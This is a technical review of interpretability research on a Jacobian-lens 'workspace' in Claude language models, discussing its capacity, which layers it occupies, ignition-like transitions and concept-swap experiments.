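With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about $10^{100}$ ways to choose 25 vectors, which is too many to try them all. Gurnee and colleagues instead use gradient pursuit, which adds one vector at a time. The remainder starts as the whole activation. Each round finds the J-lens vector with the largest inner product with the remainder, adds it to the active set, and adjusts the weights of all the active vectors in the direction that most reduces the error. The new remainder is the activation minus the weighted sum of the active vectors. After $k$ rounds, that weighted sum is the estimate of the J-space component. Because the method picks the best vector at each round without considering later choices, it may miss the point in J-space nearest to the activation.

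Gradient pursuit gives a different list from the J-lens readout, which ranks tokens by their inner product with the original activation. Suppose an activation is the vector for "spider" plus half the vector for "web", where these two vectors are at right angles, and the vector for "spiders" has a cosine of 0.9 with "spider" and 0 with "web". The scores are 1 for "spider", 0.9 for "spiders" and 0.5 for "web", so the top two entries of the readout are two forms of one word. Gradient pursuit picks "spider" first and subtracts it. This leaves half the vector for "web", which has no overlap with "spiders", so the second pick is "web".

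### Twenty-five vectors and a tenth of the variance

This procedure can run for any number of rounds, so it needs a stopping rule. Each added vector can improve the fit a little even if it has nothing to do with the activation, and these gains become considerable when there are many vectors to choose from. In a space of 2,560 dimensions, the best match among 100,000 random directions would account for about 0.75% of a random activation's squared length, and 25 well-chosen directions would together account for more than 10%.

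Gurnee and colleagues compare how well J-lens vectors and a random set of the same size reconstruct an activation. They define occupancy as the number of vectors at which the next J-lens vector improves the reconstruction by less than the next random one. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, occupancy is near zero in the first third of the layers and then rises to a median plateau of about 25, although it varies with the context. At that number of vectors, the J-lens vectors never explained more than an additional 10% of the activation's variance beyond what the random set explained, at any workspace layer measured.

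The strictness of this comparison depends on how the random vectors are chosen. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If the random vectors point evenly in all directions, a set that favoured the high-variance directions would outperform them even if none of its vectors corresponded to concepts. A stricter control could therefore lower both figures. Lower figures would not weaken the claim that the J-space is a small part of the activation, but this possibility makes 25 less reliable as a count of what is active.

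Dehaene and Naccache objected that 25 is too high for a close parallel with people, whose working memory typically has three or four slots. They suggested that the number might be inflated because the method counts output tokens, and several tokens may describe different facets of one object or scene. The true content might then be closer to a single "state of mind" than to dozens of separate items. The occupancy measure cannot distinguish these possibilities because it counts vectors without grouping them into ideas. Anthropic was still revising its paper during this exchange, and later analyses addressed the question more directly.

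### Word lists

In one experiment, the model reads lists of 80 words separated by commas. At each comma, the researchers check which of the list's words appear among the top 25 J-lens tokens at any layer of the workspace band. When the words are unrelated, about six of those read so far are present at any comma. The number does not grow as the list continues, because all but the most recent few drop out. At a single layer, L79, only one or two are present. The count for the whole band is higher because different layers can hold different words at the same position.

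Lists from a single category give a very different result. After the single word "shark", the readout already includes "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Within the first few items of such a list, nearly all 80 words are present somewhere in the band, including words the model has not read yet. The model cannot be remembering words it has not read, so Gurnee and colleagues conclude that it represents the category, and that this representation consists of the vectors for the category's members. No single layer can show all 80 words, because the test admits only 25 tokens per layer.

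When the category changes, the old words quickly disappear from the readout. In a list of eight animals followed by eight colours, colour words dominated the readout after the first colour, and most of the animals were gone. The same happened with four blocks of 20 words, each from a different category. Each category appeared at the start of its block, stayed until the end, and disappeared within a few words of the next block. Within a block, individual words remained long after the model had read them, so reading more tokens does not by itself remove a word.

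These results support the reply to Dehaene and Naccache, who now describe the J-space as holding one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total. The comparison with human memory is still loose, because human memory experiments ask people to retain the items, whereas here the model was only reading. Its attention heads could retrieve any earlier word if it became relevant, so there was little need to keep old words active. The J-space held six unrelated words here, but it might hold more if a task required them.

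### Two tasks at once

Dehaene and Naccache also proposed looking for interference between tasks, since a limited workspace makes it hard for people to attend to two things at once. Anthropic's version extends the experiment in which a model copies a sentence while concentrating on something else. The prompt now names two things to concentrate on, either two unrelated concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or a concept and a calculation, such as citrus fruits and 3² − 2.

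When the instructions name two concepts, words for both alternate in the readout at one token of the copied sentence, and neither appears at another. When they pair a concept with a calculation, the concept appears at one token and the answer at the other. Gurnee and colleagues took the tokens where one task's content was in the J-lens top ten and measured how often the other task's content was there too. As a control, they measured the second task's content on a different prompt, where each instruction appeared alone.

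| Pair of tasks | Co-occupancy | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and a computed answer | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Two concepts therefore share tokens about as often as they would if neither affected the other, but a concept and a computed answer share tokens less than a third as often as the control predicts.

A simple limit on the number of items would not produce this pattern, because both pairs contain two items. Something about the calculation seems to keep other content out while it is in progress. However, adding a second task has only a modest effect. The answer reached the top five at some point in the response in 95% of trials when the calculation was the only task, and in 72% when the model also had to think about a concept. The model can largely avoid the conflict by using different tokens for the two tasks. Dehaene and Naccache accept that the results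 point to a system of limited capacity, but say it is unclear whether its limits resemble those of the human workspace.

### What lies outside the J-space

These experiments measure how much is active at one moment. A separate matter is how much of the model's whole repertoire could ever appear in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to estimate this, including one with a million features at L50. They apply the J-lens to each feature's direction, which gives a score $s$ for every token in the vocabulary, and compute the excess kurtosis of those scores:

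$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(s - \bar{s})^4]}{\big(\mathbb{E}[(s - \bar{s})^2]\big)^2} - 3$$

They call this the lens kurtosis, $\kappa$. It is zero if the scores follow a normal distribution and high if a few tokens score far above the rest. For example, if ten tokens out of 100,000 scored 22 standard deviations above the mean of an otherwise normal distribution, $\kappa$ would be about 21.

A feature for numeric constraints and ranges has a lens kurtosis ($\kappa$) of 20.9, higher than that of about 99.9% of features. Its top J-lens tokens are forms of the word "limit" in several languages. It activates on phrases such as "restricted by a half-plane", where the model is not about to output "limit". Features with low lens kurtosis mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping. One marks the loop variable in a decrementing for-loop ($\kappa = 0.3$), and another marks the first digit of a page range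 in an academic citation ($\kappa = 0.5$). Their top J-lens tokens have no apparent connection with what they detect.

High kurtosis alone does not make a feature part of the workspace, because features that trigger the next word also point at a few tokens. The researchers classify a feature as "motor" if the actual next token is among its ten strongest J-lens tokens in more than 10% of the cases where the feature is most active. After motor features are removed, the share of the dictionary above the kurtosis baseline peaks at about 15%. The remaining features above the baseline activate more strongly than average and, in the later part of the workspace band, less often. Flaws in the autoencoder affect this estimate, since it may combine content from inside and outside the J-space in one feature. The estimate also misses any concept that the model can use flexibly but that no small group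 of tokens describes.

Much of the information outside the J-space is meaningful content. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether the J-space records who does what to whom, using pairs such as "The doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor", which differ only in the roles. In three open models, a linear probe recovered the roles almost perfectly from the full residual stream, but did worse from the J-space component than from a random subspace of the same rank. The random subspace serves as a control because the J-space component has far fewer effective dimensions than the full activation and would probably lose some information for that reason alone. Since it lost more than the random subspace did, Dawlah and colleagues conclude that the models represent roles mainly outside the J-space. Even an accurate count of active concepts would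 therefore not show which proposition a model is representing.

### How much depends on $k$ and the vocabulary

The limit on active vectors is part of the definition, so one might suspect that the J-space is small only because the researchers made it so. Ostrow and colleagues help to separate the model's contribution from theirs. They break the averaged Jacobian into independent channels. A push along direction $v_i$ in the middle layer comes out along direction $u_i$ at the end, multiplied by a strength $\sigma_i$. If $w_q$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $q$, the J-lens vector for that token is

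$$j_q = \sum_i \sigma_i\, \langle u_i, w_q \rangle\, v_i$$

The channels and their strengths come from the trained network. The list of tokens comes from the tokeniser's designers, and the researchers set the rule that only $k$ tokens may be active, with nonnegative weights.

The value of $k$ varies in practice. Gurnee and colleagues use 16 to split concept vectors and 10 for most of their ablations. Occupancy is less arbitrary than these settings because the comparison with random vectors determines where the count stops. Occupancy also follows the structure of the model. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) repeated the measurement on two models that apply the same layers several times. In Ouro-2.6B, which runs through its 48 layers four times, there were four separate workspace bands. In Huginn-0125, which repeats a core of four layers, occupancy stayed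 level throughout the repetitions and changed in a single step at the layers after them. A fixed limit on $k$ would not produce these patterns. The word-list results do not depend on $k$, since they use the ranked readout, and the main findings held when the researchers changed the cut-off of 25.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) tests $k$ directly by swapping either the J-space component of an activation or the remainder, then measuring the model's rate of acceptance in the task. Without a swap, the rate was 46.7%. At every limit $k$ from 5 to 200 vectors, swapping the remainder reduced the rate to zero, while swapping the J-space component left it between 45.0% and 46.7%. The division between the two parts was therefore stable across this range, at least for an effect that lies entirely outside the J-space. Repeating the sweep on an effect inside the J-space would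 be more informative, because a small $k$ might cut off vectors that matter there.

The vocabulary probably distorts the figures more than $k$ does, in either direction. Butlin and colleagues point out that "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" may each have a token though they share a meaning, which would inflate a count of concepts. "Sheepdog" may have none, which would make the count too low. The share of variance should also grow with a richer vocabulary. The oracle lens's figure of 31% is consistent with this, although it comes from a different model and follows a correction. The 10% figure is thus a limit on what single-token vectors capture, and a workspace that also held multi-token concepts could take up considerably more of the activation.

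The counting method can also affect the result. Wang and Reid first obtained two of their results by listing the top eight tokens in the readout, but neither held when they measured again with sparse decomposition. Nanda accepts that models have some such working memory but is not convinced of every detail in the paper's account of its structure, and suspects that some details may not hold in other models. Differences between conditions measured the same way, such as related and unrelated lists, are therefore more reliable than any single number for the J-space's capacity.

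## Which layers it occupies and how concepts enter it

The J-lens gives a vector for every token at every layer, so by definition every layer has a J-space. But in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, hardly any of these vectors are active. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses five further measurements to argue that the J-space acts as a workspace only between about L38 and L92. The paper reports results for 25 evenly spaced layers, about four percentage points apart, so neither boundary can be more precise than that.

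### Five measurements of the band

One measurement compares the geometry of the J-lens vectors at different layers. For each layer, take a table of how similar every vector is to every other, and call the centred version $K_\ell$. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores how well the tables from two layers agree:

$$\text{CKA}(\ell, m) = \frac{\langle K_\ell, K_m\rangle}{\|K_\ell\|\,\|K_m\|}$$

CKA compares only how each layer's directions relate to one another, so two layers can score 1 even if one is a rotated copy of the other. Across all pairs of layers, the scores form three blocks: roughly the first third of the model, a long middle stretch and a few layers at the end. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the change between blocks is more gradual in some models, and that skipping layers makes it look sharper than it is.

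CKA shows where the geometry changes, and the other four measurements address what the vectors do on either side. Next-token accuracy is how often the model's actual prediction is among the top few tokens in the readout. Readout kurtosis is lens kurtosis calculated for the readouts of activations instead of feature directions. Persistence is how often the same token tops the readout at nearby positions, compared with positions in shuffled order. Effective dimension is the fraction of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture most of the variation among the J-lens vectors.

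| Measurement | First third | Around L38 | Around L92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token accuracy | Near zero | Small rise, then a slow climb | Steep jump |
| Readout kurtosis | Near zero | Starts to rise | Falls |
| Persistence | Near chance | Sharp rise | Falls back towards chance |
| Effective dimension | Small | Sharp rise | Second, smaller rise |

At the band's lower boundary, the readouts begin to contain distinct words that last for several positions. At the upper boundary, they turn into predictions of the next token. Their accuracy rises, but their persistence falls because the next token changes at every position. Both stages are visible when Claude is told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence that contains "crookedly". Partway through that word, the readout shows "thinking", "fruit" and "orange" at various layers of the band. In the last few layers, which the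 paper calls "motor" layers, it switches to "edly", the next fragment Claude will write.

The upper boundary is easier to trust because the J-lens has few layers left to approximate there, and we know its readout should approach the model's output. Still, Gurnee and colleagues chose the boundary's position after looking at the data, and they have no principled test for distinguishing workspace representations from motor ones. Predicted next tokens also sometimes appear in the middle of the band.

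### An empty third or a blind spot?

All five measurements come from the J-lens, so they are not independent of one another. If the averaged Jacobian at some early layer were mostly noise, the readout would be an almost random list of tokens. It would rarely contain the next token, no token would stand out, and none would persist. A single failure of the lens could therefore produce the first three entries in the table's first column.

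The fourth row suggests how the lens might fail. In the early layers, the J-lens vectors lie close to a small subspace, so the lens barely responds to most directions in the residual stream and would miss any concept that the model stores along them. Yan and colleagues also found that the lens's errors grow with distance from the output, which is another reason for caution. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers only do low-level parsing or hold content that the model could verbalise, in a form that the lens cannot read.

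Other lenses do not settle the matter. The logit lens is also noisy in the early layers, and the tuned lens hardly uses the activation there, although it is trained to use anything that helps. This suggests that early activations contain little that a linear map can use to predict the next token, but they could still contain an unspoken concept.

The model's weights provide a check that doesn't require a lens. For any direction in the residual stream, one can calculate how strongly each attention head in the next layer would respond to it. If the responses vary greatly between heads, some heads specialise in that direction. Gurnee and colleagues computed this variation for the directions that individual MLP neurons write to, on a scale where a random direction scores 1. The score rises moderately above 1 at the start of the band and soon drops back. The model's wiring therefore changes at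 this depth, but the rise doesn't show that a workspace starts there, and it provides no evidence about where the workspace ends.

The lens-free arithmetic experiment bears more on the later layers. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, editing the first intermediate result, 21, changed the answer only at around L71, and editing the second, 42, only at around L79. Editing the final answer, 49, worked only in the last few layers. This order is consistent with a band of layers that handles intermediate steps, followed by layers that produce the output. Researchers using measures of shared information have also found a distinct group of middle layers, which they call a synergistic core.

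### What ignition would look like

The neuronal version of global workspace theory also predicts an abrupt change at the lower boundary. In Dehaene and Naccache's account of ignition, a stimulus that crosses the threshold of awareness sets off a sudden, self-amplifying change in brain activity about 250 milliseconds after it appears. A weaker stimulus causes only a local wave of activity that soon dies away. When experimenters repeat a stimulus exactly at the threshold, the brain responds strongly on some trials and weakly on others, with few responses in between, so the distribution of responses is bimodal.

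Dehaene and Naccache wrote that ignition in the J-space "remains to be fully demonstrated". They allowed that a concept in the workspace can vary in intensity, but held that its presence should be all-or-nothing. They proposed showing a multimodal model a picture at increasing contrast. The J-space should respond abruptly at some level of contrast, while activity in earlier layers should rise steadily. At the threshold, repeated runs should split into two groups. They also asked for a test of competition between concepts.

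Anthropic added an experiment for each request. In the competition test, Claude had two things to concentrate on while copying a sentence. For graded input, the researchers used mixtures of two words instead of pictures.

### The mixed-embedding test

A transformer starts by looking up an embedding for each token, the vector with which that position enters the first layer. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of the embeddings for two countries, $A$ and $B$:

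$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the model receives country $B$, at $\alpha = 1$ it receives country $A$, and in between it receives a blended vector that corresponds to no token. The researchers combined sixteen pairs of countries with forty sentences, giving 640 combinations. For each combination, they raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and recorded the activation $h_\ell(\alpha)$ at the blended position at every layer.

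They then measured how far the activation had moved along the straight line from its value for pure $B$ to its value for pure $A$. Written out, this projection share is

$$p_\ell(\alpha) = \frac{\langle h_\ell(\alpha) - h_\ell(0),\; h_\ell(1) - h_\ell(0)\rangle}{\|h_\ell(1) - h_\ell(0)\|^2}$$

The share is always 0 at one end and 1 at the other, and it does not involve the J-lens. If a layer simply passed the blend on, its share would equal $\alpha$. The early layers come fairly close to this. From about L38, the share stays near 0 or near 1 for most values of $\alpha$ and switches between them at a threshold.

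An appendix measures how abrupt the switch is. The transition width is the change in $\alpha$ that takes the share from 10% to 90%, so it would be 0.8 for a proportional response and close to 0 for a perfect switch. The width falls steeply between about L21 and L42, so most of the sharpening seems to happen before the band begins, and L38 is near the end of that range. This is compatible with a workspace that receives an interpretation after earlier layers have determined it, but the sharpening is less closely aligned with the start of the band than the phrase "at the workspace onset" implies.

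The J-space settles slightly ahead of the rest of the activation. The researchers calculated one width for the component along the two countries' J-lens vectors and another for what remained after removing the sixteen most active J-lens vectors. The J-space width was somewhat smaller throughout and reached its minimum earlier. The J-lens rankings show a similar progression. A few layers into the model, a country's name begins to rank highly for unambiguous inputs but not for blends. By L38, one of the two names ranks highly even for the most ambiguous blend. The gap in width is hard to interpret, though, because the remainder includes every other difference between the two names, such as their spelling, and settling those may be less necessary.

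To test for bimodality, the researchers looked at individual trials at the value of $\alpha$ where each pair's average response was most ambiguous. In early layers, the shares clustered around 0.5. About halfway through the model, most J-space shares were near 0 or 1, while many of the remainder's shares were still near 0.5. By the middle of the band, both had two peaks, with more distinct peaks in the J-space.

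This bimodality is weaker evidence than the same pattern in a brain. In the neuroscience experiments, an identical stimulus produces different responses on different trials. A forward pass gives the same activations for the same input, so here the split is between different sentences. Sentences that each switch sharply, but at their own thresholds, should produce two peaks. Suppose the thresholds are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 and the transition width is 0.05. At $\alpha = 0.5$, only a quarter of the sentences will have a share between 10% and 90%. With a width of 0.8, all of them will. The bimodality therefore follows largely from the sharpness of the transitions and adds little evidence beyond it.

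The mixed-embedding test also differs from the one Dehaene and Naccache requested, in which a single stimulus starts out too weak to enter the workspace and then grows stronger. In the mixed-embedding test, one country fades in as the other fades out, and even the most ambiguous blend ends up in the J-space as one of the two. This shows a sharp choice between interpretations, but not a threshold below which a concept stays out. In their revised commentary, Dehaene and Naccache accept that later layers quickly reach an all-or-none representation of one possibility. The experiment they requested would still be worth doing.

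### Sharp boundaries without a workspace

A deep nonlinear network could produce this kind of boundary without having a workspace. Imagine that each layer pushes the projection share slightly towards the nearer end, according to the function

$$f(p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

This leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 where they are and moves every other value a little. A share of 0.55 becomes 0.575 after one layer and 0.999 after eight. At the midpoint, the slope of the combined function grows by a factor of 1.5 with each layer and reaches about 58 after ten. The toy network's output is nearly a step function, even though nothing in the network competes for entry or broadcasts anything.

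This behaviour also makes sense given a language model's training, which contains only whole tokens. The model never has to represent a place that is 60% one country and 40% another, so layers that pull an unfamiliar vector towards the nearest familiar one would do no harm and might remove noise. Under the simplest version of this explanation, repeated small pushes should keep making the boundary sharper, but in Sonnet 4.5 it stays about equally sharp after L38. This levelling off could reflect the resolution of the experiment, because the measured width cannot fall far below the spacing between the tested values of $\alpha$.

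Sharp boundaries in the residual stream were known before the J-space. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) identified regions where small changes to an activation hardly affect a transformer's output, separated by boundaries where the output is highly sensitive to such changes. Similar prompts tend to fall in the same region and lead to similar predictions. The regions appear much larger than the polytopes of earlier research, which are the pieces into which a network's nonlinearities divide its activation space. Stable regions emerge during training and become more distinct with further training or in larger models.

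Janiak and colleagues changed an activation and measured the effect on the output, while Gurnee and colleagues changed the input and followed the effect through the layers. Stable regions emerge during training, so depth and nonlinearity alone are probably not enough to produce them, and the toy network above is at best part of the explanation. Janiak and colleagues found these regions in the residual stream without using the J-space, so the mixed-embedding test is good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 has settled on an interpretation by about L38, but much weaker evidence that settling consists of a concept entering a workspace. A useful control would blend tokens that differ only in something the paper places mostly outside the J-space, such as a grammatical property. If those blends switched just as sharply at the same depth, the switch would not be specific to workspace content.

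### The Ignition Index

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, attempted to measure ignition with a single number and compare it across 12 open models: nine ordinary transformers from the GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2 families, two Mamba models and the looped model Huginn. The method fits a linear probe at every layer to predict a linguistic property of the input, then fits an S-shaped curve to the probe's accuracy as a function of depth:

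$$\text{Acc}(\ell) = y_{\min} + \frac{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ell - \ell_0)}}$$

Here $y_{\min}$ and $y_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest accuracies, and $\ell_0$ is the layer at the midpoint of the rise between them. The Ignition Index is the steepness $\beta$, and accuracy goes from 10% to 90% of the rise in $4.39/\beta$ layers. Five of the seven tasks concern whether a sentence is grammatical, one concerns the type of a named entity, and one concerns the grammatical role of a verb's subject. Rahbar repeated each task at six levels of signal strength by masking different shares of the input tokens.

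In the theory, the S-shaped curve relates the brain's response to the strength of the stimulus. The index replaces strength with depth, so it measures how suddenly information becomes readable from one layer to the next. The index could be high without any ignition if information appeared suddenly at one layer but still increased smoothly with the strength of the input.

The average index was 130.0 for ordinary transformers, 111.0 for Huginn and 68.7 for Mamba. As a control, Rahbar shuffled the labels so that the probes had nothing real to learn, and the average across the 11 models that completed this control fell from 113.1 to 11.8. The fitting procedure capped $\beta$ at 300, and 23% of the fits reached this cap, mostly when the signal was weak. Excluding those fits raised the ratio of the transformer average to the Mamba average from 1.89 to 2.12. These checks make it unlikely that the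 gap comes from the labels or the cap, but they do not show that it is related to a workspace.

Several predictions failed. Huginn should have scored highest, because its loops resemble the brain's recurrent activity, but it scored below the transformer average. It reached 234.8 only when Rahbar measured across repetitions of the loop instead of across layers. The index did not rise consistently with model size or signal strength, and some models scored highest on weak or intermediate signals. The signal-strength result is a problem for an index of ignition, since a strong stimulus should cross the threshold more decisively than a weak one.

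There are also reasons to doubt the index values. If $\ell$ counts layers, as in the definition, an index of 130 means that accuracy rises within 0.03 of a layer, and an index of 68.7 means 0.06. Accuracy is measured only once per layer, so the data cannot distinguish between the two. The results also vary with the setup. Pythia-1.4B scores 175.65 in the main comparison, but in a separate analysis of its training, which used 200 sentences per task, it stays near zero from step 4,000 to the end. The smaller Pythia-410M scores about 40 to 55 during the first 128 steps, when it has learned very little. Its average rises from 39.57 to 66.02 at step 256, but the high starting value suggests that the index partly measures something other than learned structure. Finally, most of the tasks test grammar, which the J-space account treats as largely automatic. The index therefore provides little evidence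 for or against ignition in the J-space.

### What decides which concepts enter

The mixtures and the index do not explain why some information enters the J-space and some does not. The strength of the input cannot be the whole explanation, because the same text can have different effects. In one experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, Claude read a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When the question before the passage asked for the next word, Claude correctly supplied an adjective, but no word for "adjective" appeared among the top ten J-lens tokens at any position in the passage. When the question asked for the next word's part of speech, such words appeared at three positions. The model used the information in both cases, but the label entered the J-space only when the task required it.

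This looks like the selection that global workspace theory requires, but its mechanism is still unknown. Butlin and colleagues point out that understanding the mechanism might change the current view that the workspace has limited capacity and that whether a concept enters depends on what the workspace already contains.

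## Swapping concepts to test whether the model uses them

Gurnee and colleagues test whether Claude uses the concepts in its J-space by swapping one concept for another partway through a forward pass and checking whether the output changes to match.

### How a swap works

Suppose we want to replace a source token $s$, such as "spider", with a target token $t$, such as "ant". Put their J-lens vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $V = [v_s\ v_t]$. The pseudoinverse of that matrix, $V^{\dagger}$, gives the two weights with which $v_s$ and $v_t$ together come closest to the activation $h$. These weights are the coordinates $c$. The swap exchanges them, an operation written $\sigma$, and leaves the rest of $h$ as it was:

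$$c = V^{\dagger}h \qquad\qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Take a model with three numbers in its residual stream, where $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (2.3, 0.4, 3)$. The activation is $2v_s + 0.5v_t + (0, 0, 3)$, so its coordinates are $(2, 0.5)$. After the exchange they are $(0.5, 2)$, and the new activation is

$$h' = 0.5\,v_s + 2\,v_t + (0, 0, 3) = (1.7,\ 1.6,\ 3)$$

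The third number stays at 3 because its axis is at right angles to both vectors. A real model has thousands of dimensions in place of that axis.

The pseudoinverse is necessary because J-lens vectors can overlap, as *J-Space* points out. In the example, the inner products of $h$ with the two vectors are 2.3 for "spider" and 1.7 for "ant", and each includes a contribution from the other vector. If we treated these scores as the coordinates and exchanged them, we would get $(2.06, 0.88, 3)$, in which "spider" still scores higher than "ant". The correct swap exchanges the scores exactly, giving 1.7 for "spider" and 2.3 for "ant".

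Writing the swap in another form shows when it does nothing:

$$h' = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

The swap changes the activation in proportion to how much more active the source concept is than the target concept. If neither is active at some layer, the swap changes nothing there. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept, because the concept may not have been stored along its J-lens vector.

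In most experiments the researchers apply the swap at every token position and across a range of layers, so that attention heads can't copy the original concept from an unedited position. Nanda expects errors in the J-lens vectors to matter more for interventions than for readouts, because an edit leaves part of the old concept in place and also adds whatever else the new vector contains. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, a public tool for trying swaps on open models, comes with a warning that swaps on smaller models easily overshoot and that getting the desired result required editing fewer layers.

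### Naming a sport and naming an injected thought

The simplest test is the sport-naming task. Just before Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers, "Soccer" is prominent in the J-lens readout, and swapping it for "Rugby" changes the answer from "Soccer" to "Rugby". The researchers repeated this in fourteen categories, using only targets outside the model's ten most likely answers, and the swaps reliably moved those targets towards the top of the output. Nanda's team found a positive but weak effect with the same kind of swap on Qwen 3.6 27B.

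A successful swap here is weak evidence of a workspace, because it may only make a particular word more likely just before the model produces its output.

A second experiment separates whether a word is available to the model from whether the model is pushed to say it. In the prompt, someone claims to be able to inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and asks whether the model detects one and what it is about. Gurnee and colleagues begin the model's reply for it with a claim that it has detected a thought. When nothing is injected, the model's most likely answer is "elephant". The J-lens already shows "elephant" at the comma after "If so" in the question, which suggested to the researchers that the model was partly reading its answer from the J-space at that point.

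They then added a single J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", at every token of the user's message. Across 100 concepts, the model named the injected one in the majority of trials. It said "lightning" only where its reply called for the content of the thought, so the vector made the word available without making the model say it immediately. Because the reply already contained the claim of detection, the experiment doesn't test whether the model can tell whether a concept was injected.

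### Splitting a concept vector

Neither experiment shows that the J-space is special, because some other direction that represents rugby might have worked just as well. To check this, the researchers needed a representation of each concept that did not come from the J-lens. They recorded the activation just before Claude answered a request to "Tell me about" the concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then used gradient pursuit to split this vector into a J-space component, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder.

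The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. When the researchers repeated the naming experiment with each part at the same strength, swapping the J-space component brought the target into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest of the concept vector and 88% for pure J-lens vectors. In the injection experiment, the rest of the vector also produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength.

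The researchers used clamping to see how the remainder produced its few successes. They first ran the model on the prompt without intervening and recorded the relevant J-lens coordinates at every layer and position. They then ran it again with the remainder swapped and kept resetting those coordinates to the recorded values, so that the new concept could not enter the J-space along them. With clamping, the remainder's success rate in the naming experiment fell from 5% to zero, and its effect in the injection experiment fell nearly to zero.

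Part of this difference follows from how the J-lens works. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that a token's J-lens vector is, to first order, the steepest direction for steering the model towards that token across contexts. The remainder is what is left of a concept after the best-matching J-lens vectors are removed, so it should be poor at making the model say the concept's name. This does not guarantee the result, because swaps are large edits to particular prompts, but it makes the 88% and the 5% less surprising.

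The experiment also scales the two components to the same length. The J-space component has 6.5% of the variance, so its natural length is about a quarter of the full vector's, while the remainder's is about 97%. Making the lengths equal therefore strengthens the J-space component almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The result shows which component has more effect at equal length, not how much each contributes at its natural strength.

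### Changing an unstated step

Experiments on reasoning are a harder test, because the definition of the J-lens does not guarantee that a swap will work. On the question of how many legs the animal that spins webs has, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6.

Other examples involve plans and decisions instead of facts. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model normally completes the couplet with "the coming fight", and the J-lens already shows "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". Because the swap also changed the word before the rhyme, from "coming" to "morning", the model seems to have chosen that word to fit the ending it had planned. "Morning light" is a common phrase, though, so the vector for "light" may have made "morning" more likely by association.

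In another prompt, the model sees a series of past choices between A and B, ending with A. It is told that the latest outcome made it either happy or sad, and has to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. At the final full stop, the J-lens shows words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, although both prompts mention both strategies. Swapping these concepts changed the answer from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one. Nanda found this particularly convincing because he saw no good reason for a full stop to carry the decision unless later steps would use it. The result is also hard to explain by word association, because "switch" has no general connection with the letter B and implies it here only because the last choice was A.

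Nanda's team has similar, suggestive evidence from Qwen 3.6 27B. When this model reads ambiguous text, Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean" appear, as we saw earlier. When the team steered against these tokens, the model more often missed the point of the text. It normally recognises "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun, but in one steered reply it praised the egg's nutritional value instead. Steering at any single position did not work, and removing the directions had little effect. Nanda calls the results preliminary because it is hard to rule out that strong steering merely damages the model.

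Gurnee and colleagues tested this more systematically with 50 two-hop prompts, replacing each original concept with one picked at random from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the model's first choice became the answer implied by the replacement, not the replacement itself. This happened in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A related experiment on whether one concept serves many functions suggests a reason for the failures. Swaps in that experiment failed mostly for concepts that were only weakly active beforehand.

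### Does the vector already contain the answer?

A two-hop swap from "spider" to "ant" could change the answer from "8" to "6" without the model looking up how many legs an ant has. The J-lens vector for "spider" might overlap with the one for "8", and the vector for "ant" might overlap with the one for "6". The swap would then also remove some of the "8" vector and add some of the "6" vector.

This is a realistic worry because averaging over contexts keeps associations that hold in most of them. Nanda describes how it could arise with the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The direction for Paris may be roughly the sum of the direction for France and a general "capital city" direction, or a direction for Frenchness may contribute to both Paris and France. The model could then compute "capital city" and "French" in parallel and add them to get Paris. Swapping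 France for another country would change the answer even though the model never derived the capital from the country.

The same problem affects one of the paper's multilingual examples. When the model is asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English words "big" and "bigger" are active in its middle layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changes its answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". This may show that the model finds the opposite in English and then translates it. But Nanda expects the vectors for a word in two languages to overlap substantially, so editing the English word may partly edit the Chinese one directly.

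Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping intermediate concepts works only because their vectors also contain the answer. At different ranges of layers, they swapped either the intermediate concepts ("spider" and "ant") or the answers ("8" and "6"). If so, both swaps should start working at the same depth. Among successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier. Nanda accepts this as evidence against the hidden-answer explanation. He adds that in the middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept had more effect than swapping the answer, whereas a shared Frenchness direction should have made the two about equally effective.

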